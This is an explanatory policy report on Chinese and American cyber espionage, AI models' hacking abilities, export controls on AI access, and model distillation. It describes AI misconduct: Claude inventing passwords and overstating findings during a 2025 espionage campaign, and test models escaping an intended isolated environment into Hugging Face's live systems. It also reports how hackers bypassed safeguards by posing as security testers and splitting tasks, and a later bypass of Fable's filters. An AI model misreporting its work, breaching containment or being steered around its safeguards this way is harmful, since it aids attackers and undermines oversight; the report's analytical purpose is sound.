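Chip companies have attracted spies for years because their designs are valuable and hard to reproduce. The Dutch newspaper NRC reported in 2023 that hackers linked to China had spent more than two years inside the network of NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, and stolen chip designs. The security company Proofpoint found that three groups working in China's interest targeted Taiwan's chip industry between March and June 2025, sending malicious emails to chipmakers, their suppliers and investment analysts who cover them. Proofpoint thought the campaign probably reflected China's drive for self-sufficiency under American export controls. If so, the controls have made chipmakers more attractive targets by closing off legal ways to get the technology.

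Hackers have also tried to get into AI companies. OpenAI said in October 2024 that a group probably based in China had sent malicious emails to its employees, and that its security systems had blocked them. The emails show that the group was interested in OpenAI, but not what it hoped to find.

Some data center operators are hubs too, because many cloud and telephone companies keep equipment in their buildings. The news site Nextgov reported in June 2025 that American agencies thought Salt Typhoon had probably compromised Digital Realty, one of the largest operators. A hacker who gets into an operator's systems does not automatically get into its customers' servers. Volt Typhoon's intrusions into utilities could also affect data centers, which need constant electricity and cooling, but there is no published evidence that the group chose its victims for that reason.

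In August 2026, American officials announced that another group, QTFY, had broken into three Energy Department national laboratories in September 2024 (Kapko, 2026, *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies*). The department's laboratories run some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, but officials did not name the three or say what the hackers took. QTFY worked through a company in Nanjing and also targeted NASA and the Federal Reserve. Its customers included the MSS and the Chinese military, according to Help Net Security's *FBI takes down China-linked hacking network*.

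### Why punishment has had little effect

The United States has mostly responded with criminal charges, sanctions and operations to take over the hackers' equipment:

| Date | American response | Aimed at |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | FBI removes malicious software from hundreds of hijacked routers | Volt Typhoon |
| March 2024 | Charges against seven people and sanctions on two of them | APT31, a group working for the MSS |
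| September 2024 | FBI disrupts a network of more than 200,000 hijacked devices | Flax Typhoon, another Chinese state group |
| January 2025 | Sanctions on the Chinese company Sichuan Juxinhe | Salt Typhoon |
| March 2025 | Charges against 12 people | i-Soon employees, other hackers and two police officers |
| August 2026 | Seizure of three internet domains | QTFY |

Criminal charges rarely lead to trials, because the defendants live in China, which does not extradite its citizens. When the Justice Department announced the i-Soon case, it said the defendants were still at large. Charges can stop a hacker from traveling and embarrass an employer, but the MSS can hire someone else. China has adopted the same method, with similar results. In April 2025, police in Harbin put three alleged NSA agents on a wanted list over attacks on the Asian Winter Games.

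Takedowns disrupt hackers more immediately, but hackers can rebuild. After the January 2024 operation, Volt Typhoon relied more on Silent Train, which can replace a chain of hijacked devices in less than two minutes, so there is no fixed network for the FBI to seize. Investigations are also slow. The FBI had been looking into QTFY since at least 2019, seven years before it seized the group's domains.

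Better network security would make hacking harder even if Beijing's calculations did not change, but American policy has been inconsistent. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that the 1994 wiretap law required telephone companies to secure their networks against unlawful access. That November it voted two to one to withdraw the ruling, arguing that the ruling was unlawful and ineffective and that carriers had agreed to improve security voluntarily. The Trump administration had also dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, while the board was investigating Salt Typhoon.

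U.S. economic dependence on China gives Beijing some protection from stronger penalties. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that the administration had dropped plans to sanction the MSS over Salt Typhoon to avoid endangering the trade truce. China's control of rare earths was a main reason for that truce. If the report is right, China's power over rare earth supply hubs helped it avoid sanctions for breaking into telecommunications hubs.

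Neither government has much interest in banning espionage, since each would have to give up its own. Their one notable agreement on hacking, in 2015, covered only the theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions into American businesses around that time, but the decline had begun before the agreement. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

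Deterring pre-positioning is different because the main aim is to stop the other side from using its access. Retaliating against hackers who have not yet damaged anything could start the conflict the United States wants to avoid. Neither side is publicly known to have shut down the other's power or water. Fear of retaliation may explain this, or there may not yet have been a crisis serious enough for either side to use its access.

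## AI models in cyberattack and defense

Hacking a network involves looking for weak points, trying stolen passwords and searching files for anything worth taking, and few people do this well. A capable AI model can now do much of this work, and attackers can do more of it by running more copies. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own software and investigate alarms.

In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) estimated that one AI-run attempt at a simulated attack cost about £65, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At that price 10,000 attempts would cost £650,000, a small sum for an intelligence agency. American chip controls therefore do little to stop Chinese hackers from running a model that hacks well, though they can make it harder for Chinese companies to train one.

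### The campaign Anthropic found in 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organizations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. Over the next ten days it closed the hackers' accounts and warned the affected organizations.

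The hackers had told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defenses, and had split the operation into small tasks that each looked routine. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. The percentage measures the amount of work Claude did rather than its importance, since people still chose the targets and decided what to steal.

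Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check all of its output.

Outside analysts were less impressed than Anthropic. Woodward and Rogoyski cite several who found the tools unsophisticated and mostly open source, and who thought only the organization and scale of the hackers' work were new. The security researcher Dan Tentler told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get much more dependable work out of the models than other users can. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces, so other investigators could not check the attribution or the 80–90% estimate. The company also has a commercial interest in the report, which advises security teams to use AI for defense. But the report also revealed that Claude's safeguards had failed, which a company would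 be unlikely to invent.

Anthropic could watch the campaign and stop it because the hackers were using its servers, just as a cloud company can watch and cut off a customer who rents its chips. No American company can watch a group that runs an open-weight model on its own chips, so it matters how well such models can hack.

### What the tests measured

The NCSC reported on a realistic simulation of an attack on a company's network. Over 18 months, the best public models went from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, though none finished it. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model at the start of the period. The models did badly at reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and at managing several processes at once. They were also noisy, so a watching defender could detect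 them fairly easily.

In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes examined Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3. They published their assessment on July 23, a week after Moonshot announced the model and four days before it was due to release the weights. Woodward and Rogoyski give the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
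| Attempts that completed the attack | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |
| Real software flaws, out of 41, that the model turned into the most serious kind of attack | 0 | 20 on average |

A human expert would need about 20 hours for the simulated attack. K3's one success in ten looks poor, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

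1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. A model that succeeds 65% of the time needs two attempts to reach 88%. Cheap computing power can therefore make up for some lack of skill, provided nobody notices the failures. More computing power cannot help with the third test, where K3 never succeeded.

K3 succeeded in only one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Its overall cyber score is based only on the 41 software flaws. The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would get less from those models than the table shows. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The practical gap is therefore smaller than the measured one for a hacker without special access to an American model.

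Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity. By that estimate, anyone could then download a model roughly as good at cybersecurity as those the leading American companies had in March or April. Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* reports a British finding that frontier models' capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously.

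Simulations usually leave out the people who defend real networks. An accident in July 2026 gave better evidence. OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated environment. The models found an unknown flaw and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Woodward and Rogoyski blame poor containment rather than any intentions of the models' own. They also write that AI does not yet create access where an organization's basic security is sound. That claim is hard to reconcile with this case, because an organization cannot patch a flaw that nobody knows about.

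### Mythos Preview and the countries left out

In April 2026 Anthropic said that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Through a program called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to selected organizations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, instead of putting it on sale, so that they could repair their software first. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but it was unclear whether the ability to find them had improved.

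OpenAI later did something similar, saying in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest functions at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

A restricted release gives defenders a head start until attackers get an equally good model. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, that takes about half a year for hackers who rely on open weights. In that time, software makers have to write patches and users have to install them. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies, some of which sell cyber defenses, warned that organizations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

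Countries without access to Mythos Preview still get part of the benefit. A ministry in Wellington or a bank in Shanghai that runs the same browser as an office in New York gets the same repair in the next update. But Apple and Microsoft will not check the software that runs New Zealand's tax system. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, responded to Mythos Preview with guidance for defenders and business leaders. It recommended effective security controls and using AI to check one's own code. Any country can follow this sensible advice, though those without access would have to use weaker models.

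China loses more from its exclusion from the best American models because it is replacing American software with its own. Each office that switches to a Chinese operating system becomes less exposed to American companies, but it also stops benefiting when Microsoft uses those models to repair Windows. Chinese software makers can use K3, but so can their attackers, because anyone can download it.

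Allies also have reason to worry, since the US government showed in June that it could order Anthropic to withhold its models from foreigners. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a country that is cut off from frontier models but faces hackers who have them is in the same position as a poorly funded organization running old systems.

### The secret weaknesses in encryption

Most software flaws are in one program, and its maker can repair them, but a flaw in cryptography can affect every product that uses the same mathematics. Much of the internet's encryption depends on problems that are easy to create and very hard to solve. For example, anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, but nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover them from the product. Engineers are already moving to "post-quantum" methods, which rely on different problems, because a large quantum computer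 could solve the old ones.

In July 2026 researchers openly published cryptographic weaknesses that AI had discovered. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought this was about the best time for AI to become good at finding such weaknesses, because the world was just choosing its new cryptographic methods.

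On December 2, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat." Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, in which the companies said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the US government. They said that the new US post-quantum standards were unaffected and that they would not publish their methods. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that nobody has said which standards the discoveries affect, or whether they weaken those standards or break them.

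*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the experts' guesses. Several point to elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of today's web traffic. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, heard from a source he trusts that a curve called P-256 was "broken." Cryptographers use that word for any attack that is faster than it should be. The best published attack on P-256 needs about 2¹²⁸ steps. If a new attack needed 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or 268 million times fewer, a machine performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would still take about 40,000 years. A discovery can therefore alarm cryptographers without making an attack practical, although further improvements may follow.

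### What the government told first can do

The NSA both protects American secrets and steals foreign ones, and early knowledge of the attack could help it do both. It has already told operators of the most sensitive US networks to switch to post-quantum methods faster. If the attack is practical, the NSA could also decrypt messages that pass through American cables and companies but the companies cannot read. That would remove one of the main limits on what the United States can learn from the hubs it controls.

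Old messages may be the most valuable, since a new encryption method protects future traffic but not traffic that someone has already recorded. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting data now to decrypt later. The NSA has good opportunities to do the same.

The US government also had a say in who else learned of the discovery. Britain learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Chinese engineers have to work from public hints. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, called the discovery new and valid. He did not expect criminals to be able to use it and said it would remain "the domain of national security," which leaves open that a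 state could use it.

The advantage may be small or brief. There is no public evidence that the attack is practical, and Soghoian notes that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew of it. The public warning also gives China a reason to upgrade. Whitehouse said about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. If two companies found the weaknesses separately, a third could too.

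To keep its lead, the NSA is considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and a "first look" at significant AI-backed code-breaking discoveries, according to a Reuters report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the agency's request, Anthropic as early as October. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was right for the government to decide "who sees what when." Soghoian disagreed, telling Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that some experts put the best Chinese models only about 90 days behind. A long pause could therefore use up much of the American lead.

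### China's rule on reporting flaws

Since September 2021, the Chinese government has learned of many software flaws before the public has. Companies that make network products in China must report flaws in those products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. Researchers may tell a product's manufacturer about a flaw, even if the manufacturer is foreign, but may not share it with other foreigners before it is public. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud company for six months after one of the company's engineers reported a serious flaw, Log4Shell, to the American foundation that maintained the software without promptly telling the ministry.

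The rule also has a defensive purpose, because it requires manufacturers to repair the flaws. But a spy can use a flaw until users install the repair. In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how reports pass from the industry ministry to organizations that work with the Ministry of State Security. Microsoft argued in 2022 that the rule had probably helped Chinese state hackers use more previously unknown flaws. The timing is consistent with that claim, but outsiders cannot see how the hackers learned of the flaws.

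American companies have no such general duty. When US agencies discover a flaw, they decide through an interagency review whether to tell the manufacturer, and Soghoian thinks this process leans toward secrecy. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their findings without a comparable rule. A mandatory first look would bring American practice closer to China's, though only for cryptography. Each government would then receive more valuable information as AI models found more flaws. The Chinese ministry would get a steady supply of flaws that manufacturers soon repair. The NSA would learn of rarer flaws that take years to remove from the world's computers.

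### Does AI favor the attacker?

Rebecca Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) argues that neither attackers nor defenders have a general advantage in cyberspace. This contradicts the common view that attackers have the advantage because they need only one way in, while defenders must guard everything. Slayton argues that the balance depends on what a particular attacker and defender must each spend, including on skilled people and good management, and on what each stands to gain. She estimated that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, very likely cost its makers much more than it cost Iran to defend against.

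By that standard, AI helps large software companies a great deal, because they own the code, can get the best models and can send a repair to a billion devices. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in the SQLite database that only attackers knew about, early enough to repair it before they used it. The NCSC wants to extend this kind of defense to a whole country. According to Futurescot, it plans to use "red" agents to look for weaknesses and "blue" agents to detect and contain attacks as they happen.

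A small utility gains much less from AI that finds software flaws, because someone must still test the repair and perhaps stop a pump to install it. Salt Typhoon got into telephone companies through flaws that were already public, so better detection would not have helped those companies unless they also fixed the flaws. IBM found that organizations making extensive use of AI in security saved more than $2 million per breach, but well-run organizations may both adopt AI sooner and suffer less from breaches anyway.

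A model's mistakes also tend to do more harm in defense than in attack. Hackers lose a few minutes if their model invents a password, but patients may suffer if a defender's model wrongly shuts down a hospital server. Defenders therefore need more reliable models than attackers do before letting them work unsupervised. An attacker's mistakes matter mainly when somebody notices them, and a utility like the one in Littleton, where Volt Typhoon stayed for more than 300 days, may have nobody monitoring its network.

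## Who may use American AI models: access limits and copying

A closed AI model runs only on servers that its developer or a cloud partner controls, so the developer can cut customers off, as Anthropic did with the hackers it caught in 2025. This makes a leading AI company a hub much like SWIFT, and in June 2026 the US government used one such company as a chokepoint.

### The control on weights

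American officials had first tried to control copies of the models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which also capped chip sales to most countries, required a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The bureau chose the weights because a model's basic design is often public or easy to reconstruct, while producing a new set of weights takes a huge amount of computing power. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without its developer.

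The rule covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. An H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in a large training run, so 30,000 of them would take about three months to reach the threshold. BIS thought that storing such a model abroad, even in an allied country, made theft more likely. But it expected that American companies would need foreign servers to serve customers abroad well, so it planned to allow storage abroad under strict security.

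The control had little practical effect because the Trump administration gave up enforcing the rule before companies had to comply. BIS formally deleted the entry for weights in its November 2026 rule on remote access, as Morrison Foerster notes.

### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both are the same underlying model. Fable was for general use and has strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos was for selected defenders and has fewer safeguards. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could access either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the requirement applied even to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality,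 so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos again, including their foreign employees, and restored access for Anthropic's own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable stayed offline until July 1, the day after the department withdrew the controls on both models. In June the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

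SWIFT could disconnect Iranian banks without affecting others because it knew which banks were Iranian. Anthropic did not know which of its users were foreign, so a measure aimed at foreigners also cut off its American customers. Anthropic could act more selectively when it knew who the customer was. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had earlier revoked a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos without any threat of export controls.

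### Is using a model an export?

BIS had long held that using software over a network, like renting chips, was not an export. But Lutnick's letter treated access to a running model as a "release" of controlled technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this novel and notes that the department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as controlled technology.

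The letter cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a regulation against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. That regulation applies to particular countries, including China and Russia, while the letter covered every foreigner.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's best likely answer, that a user can copy a model's abilities by asking it enough questions, and finds it weak. The regulations on sharing software with foreigners inside the United States restrict source code, which programmers write, but exempt object code, which computers run. The exemption applies even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code.

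An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. The department withdrew the controls a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide. In its November rule on rented chips, BIS avoided claiming that remote use is an export.

### Why the government acted

In the letter, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or similar countries would get the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the problem and refused to fix it. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused.

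*White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their talks about the order, and nobody has published evidence for the suspicion.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the Amazon method revealed no unusual abilities. In the one case where Fable wrote code to exploit a flaw, all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic chose these tests and had a product to defend, but the claim is specific enough for others to check. Even if it is right, officials also had to consider future bypasses. Fable is Mythos behind filters, and Anthropic says it probably cannot make any model fully resistant to bypasses. If the filters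 failed badly, any customer might get the hacking abilities Anthropic had kept from the public.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had assessed the risks itself, and he pointed to the Commerce Department's AI testing center. The department has not published that assessment, and Anthropic says the same center found even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong. Kessler also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications, had not formally reviewed the letter.

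The order cutting off access to a model gave the government leverage over other developers. Under a June 2 executive order, companies may voluntarily give officials access to new models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow that process. Anthropic has since promised officials expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

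More than 100 security experts and executives asked the administration to lift the restrictions, arguing that the restrictions could help America's adversaries more than hurt them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic* (2026). In Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*, Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department official, called banning Fable while still selling Chinese companies the chips to build a rival "a gift to China".

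Zhipu's shares rose more than 30% on the following Monday. The company had also just released a new model, GLM-5.2, so the order was probably only part of the reason. *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Chinese companies already made the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. Price was a major reason. A million tokens of output cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5. The order lasted less than three weeks and could not have made many customers switch by itself, but it gave them a reason to worry about another one.

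William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that both sides of this debate are wrong. He argues that strict controls push buyers toward foreign substitutes, as happened with night-vision equipment and commercial satellites, but that if companies sell freely, some of the technology will reach China and Russia whatever the sellers promise.

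### The companies' own bans

American AI companies had been turning away Chinese customers long before the June order. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in mainland China or Hong Kong. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended its ban to any company more than 50% owned by companies based in unsupported regions, wherever it operates. The Decoder names ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies the change could affect. Anthropic justified the change by saying that Chinese law can compel companies to share data with intelligence services and that Chinese developers might copy its models.

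To enforce such bans, a company can check where a connection comes from, who pays for an account and what its owner has said about the business, but users can get around each check. RTÉ reports that some people in China connect through a VPN, which makes them appear to be elsewhere. Others buy through a foreign subsidiary or a reseller. Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those Anthropic closed with new ones. As with smuggled chips, the company may not know who uses what its customer buys.

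### What a copier gains

Distillation began as a way to make large models cheaper to run, by training a small model to match the probabilities that a large one assigns to each possible next word. Customers of a closed model usually see only the finished text, which reveals less than the probabilities do, but they can still train another model on it.

A copier can collect good answers for its own model to imitate, and step-by-step reasoning that shows how to reach them. It can also have the stronger model write practice problems or grade its own model's attempts, work that would otherwise require experts or a lot of experimentation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes all of these. It accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

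| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Programming agents, use of outside tools |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Agents, programming, data analysis, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions |

The copier does not get the model's weights, so it still needs a capable model of its own to train. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 5,000 tokens, a generous guess, the total would be 80 billion tokens, about half a percent of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V3. That is too little to replace the basic training that gives a model its general knowledge, but plenty for the later stage that teaches it to reason and use tools. The copied text is also cheap, since 80 billion tokens would cost $4 million even at Fable's price.

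A developer that copies another company's model also has to wait for that model to be released. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Copying can keep a developer close behind the leader, but the developer needs its own research to get ahead.

A Reuters report published in Deccan Chronicle as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) says that distillation could undercut chip controls, because developers can build on American models' abilities. Anthropic says that copying on this scale itself requires advanced chips. Both can be right, since a developer who copies a model needs fewer experiments but still has to train and run the resulting model.

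### How providers detect copying

The 24,000 accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each with Claude, which is not much for a busy programmer. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts. It found accounts that shared payment methods, sent requests at coordinated times and repeated slight variations of one prompt aimed at a narrow skill. It says details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led it to particular DeepSeek researchers.

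Honest customers can look like copiers, because a company testing an AI product may also send thousands of nearly identical prompts. In October 2026 Anthropic made copying harder without identifying the copiers. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, it stopped users from editing the earlier part of a conversation, which had been a way to get the model to reveal its reasoning.

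### Accusations, replies and American measures

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In material published with its September 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek said that it had not deliberately trained V3's base model on OpenAI's output, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. That is plausible, since such text was common on the web by then, but it does not address Anthropic's later claim about fraudulent accounts.

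Anthropic published totals and methods but not the underlying records, so outsiders cannot confirm who was behind the accounts. It claimed that the Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Its figures support this claim better for MiniMax than for DeepSeek, which accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, unless Anthropic missed much of DeepSeek's activity.

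Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) objects that American companies are presenting distillation, a widely accepted technique, as theft and a security threat. Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate and that developers routinely use it on their own models. It objects to copying by a competitor that got access through false accounts and broke its terms of service. It is awkward for American developers to complain about copying in general, since they trained their models on other people's writing, often without permission. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

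The American government has so far threatened more than it has done:

- In April 2026 a White House memo told agencies to share intelligence about distillation with AI companies and explore ways to hold foreign copiers accountable. It announced no sanctions, The Next Web reported.
- The same month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43–0 for the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. The bill would have the government identify, publicize and punish foreign copiers.
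- In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for covert copying on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

By mid-October BIS had listed no Chinese developer for distillation. TechRadar reported that the White House had held off blacklisting DeepSeek to avoid raising tensions with China. Listing might have little effect, since Zhipu has kept releasing models despite being on the Entity List since January 2025. Also, on BIS's traditional view, a listed company that only sends questions to an American model receives no export.

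The companies' own defenses may matter more. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that tighter blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic, together with the new limits on rented chips, are delaying Zhipu's GLM-5.5. The two measures came within weeks of each other, so it is hard to separate their effects.

### Keeping the weights from thieves

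Someone who steals a model's weights gets all its abilities, including those that safeguards block for customers, and can retrain the model to remove those safeguards. The developer cannot revoke the thief's access. Nobody has publicly shown that a government has stolen the weights of a leading closed model, but Chinese and American intelligence agencies have both broken into well-defended companies.

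The size of a model's weights helps its developer protect them from theft. Companies rarely disclose how large their closed models are, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At 4 bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. A thief could copy that in 23 minutes at a gigabyte per second, but would need 16 days at a megabyte per second. A server that writes 10,000 tokens a second sends out only about 40 kilobytes of text a second, so a developer can severely limit outgoing data without slowing its service. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to restrict the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights.

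Such a limit does not stop an employee who has permission to move the file, or an intruder who can change the limit. Developers therefore restrict how many people can reach the weights and require a second person to approve sensitive actions. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes 38 kinds of attack and five levels of security. The highest level is meant to withstand a leading state's top-priority operations, and RAND thought companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it. In one insider case, a San Francisco jury in January 2026 convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer with ties to Chinese companies, of stealing AI trade secrets, though the files he took described chips and supercomputers rather than model weights.

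### Why open weights escape these controls

A developer that publishes its weights gives up the means of control that Lutnick used in June. It cannot close users' accounts, record what they ask, or recall the copies. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone posted them online about a week later, and Meta could not recall them.

The law mostly does not restrict published models either. The 2025 American control covered only closed weights, and China's draft controls also favor open releases. If a Chinese developer distills an American model and publishes the result, anyone can use what it copied, including people whom Anthropic would refuse as customers. Sanctions on the developer might discourage its next release but would not affect copies that others have already downloaded.

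Running a large open-weight model still takes hardware. K3's weights alone would fill the memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes each, and a service with millions of users would need many more chips. Washington cannot stop a Chinese company from downloading K3, but it can limit how many Nvidia chips the company can use to run it.

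## Effects on AI research and deployment

Chinese AI developers trail American ones, but they might have trailed even without US export controls on chips. To estimate the controls' effect, researchers compare what happened with what would likely have happened without them, based on earlier trends, companies that faced no controls, and developers' accounts of what slowed them down.

Several other things confuse the comparison:

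- **Investment:** In February 2025 Alibaba pledged 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) for AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Amazon planned to spend about $100 billion in that year alone. Some of the gap in computing power would exist without any controls.
- **Talent:** Chinese universities train many of the world's best AI researchers, and good researchers can partly make up for weaker hardware.
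- **Smuggling and rental:** Chinese companies used many of the chips that Washington meant to deny them, so their recent models do not show what a working ban would do.
- **Distillation:** Developers who learn from American models need fewer experiments of their own, which hides some of the cost of having fewer chips.
- **China's import limits:** Beijing kept out chips that Washington had licensed, so part of the shortage in 2026 was its own choice.

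### Computing power

In early 2025 the United States had about 75% of the AI supercomputer performance that Pilz and colleagues could count, and China had 15%, a ratio of five to one. Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate puts the two countries at 72% and 10%, a ratio of about seven to one.

The American share of newly sold computing power was 78% in the first half of 2026, above its average since 2022. This is better evidence of a widening gap than the change between the two estimates, which used different methods.

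China's computing power could grow even as its share of the world's total shrinks. If the world's total doubled while China's share fell from 15% to 10%, China would have a third more computing power than before.

It is harder to tell how much of the gap the controls caused. In November 2023, Nvidia told investors that China and a few other restricted destinations had accounted for 20–25% of its data center revenue. If Chinese buyers had kept that share, China might have about twice its current 10%. That estimate is probably too high, because American companies have increased their spending enormously since 2023. But Chinese companies might also have spent more if they could have bought better chips.

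### How far behind the models are

The best open-weight models come from China, so their lag behind closed American models gives a rough idea of how far Chinese developers trail. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher and author Sebastian Raschka estimated this lag at about three months. He used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that scores models from different years on one scale. For each open model, he looked back to the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high.

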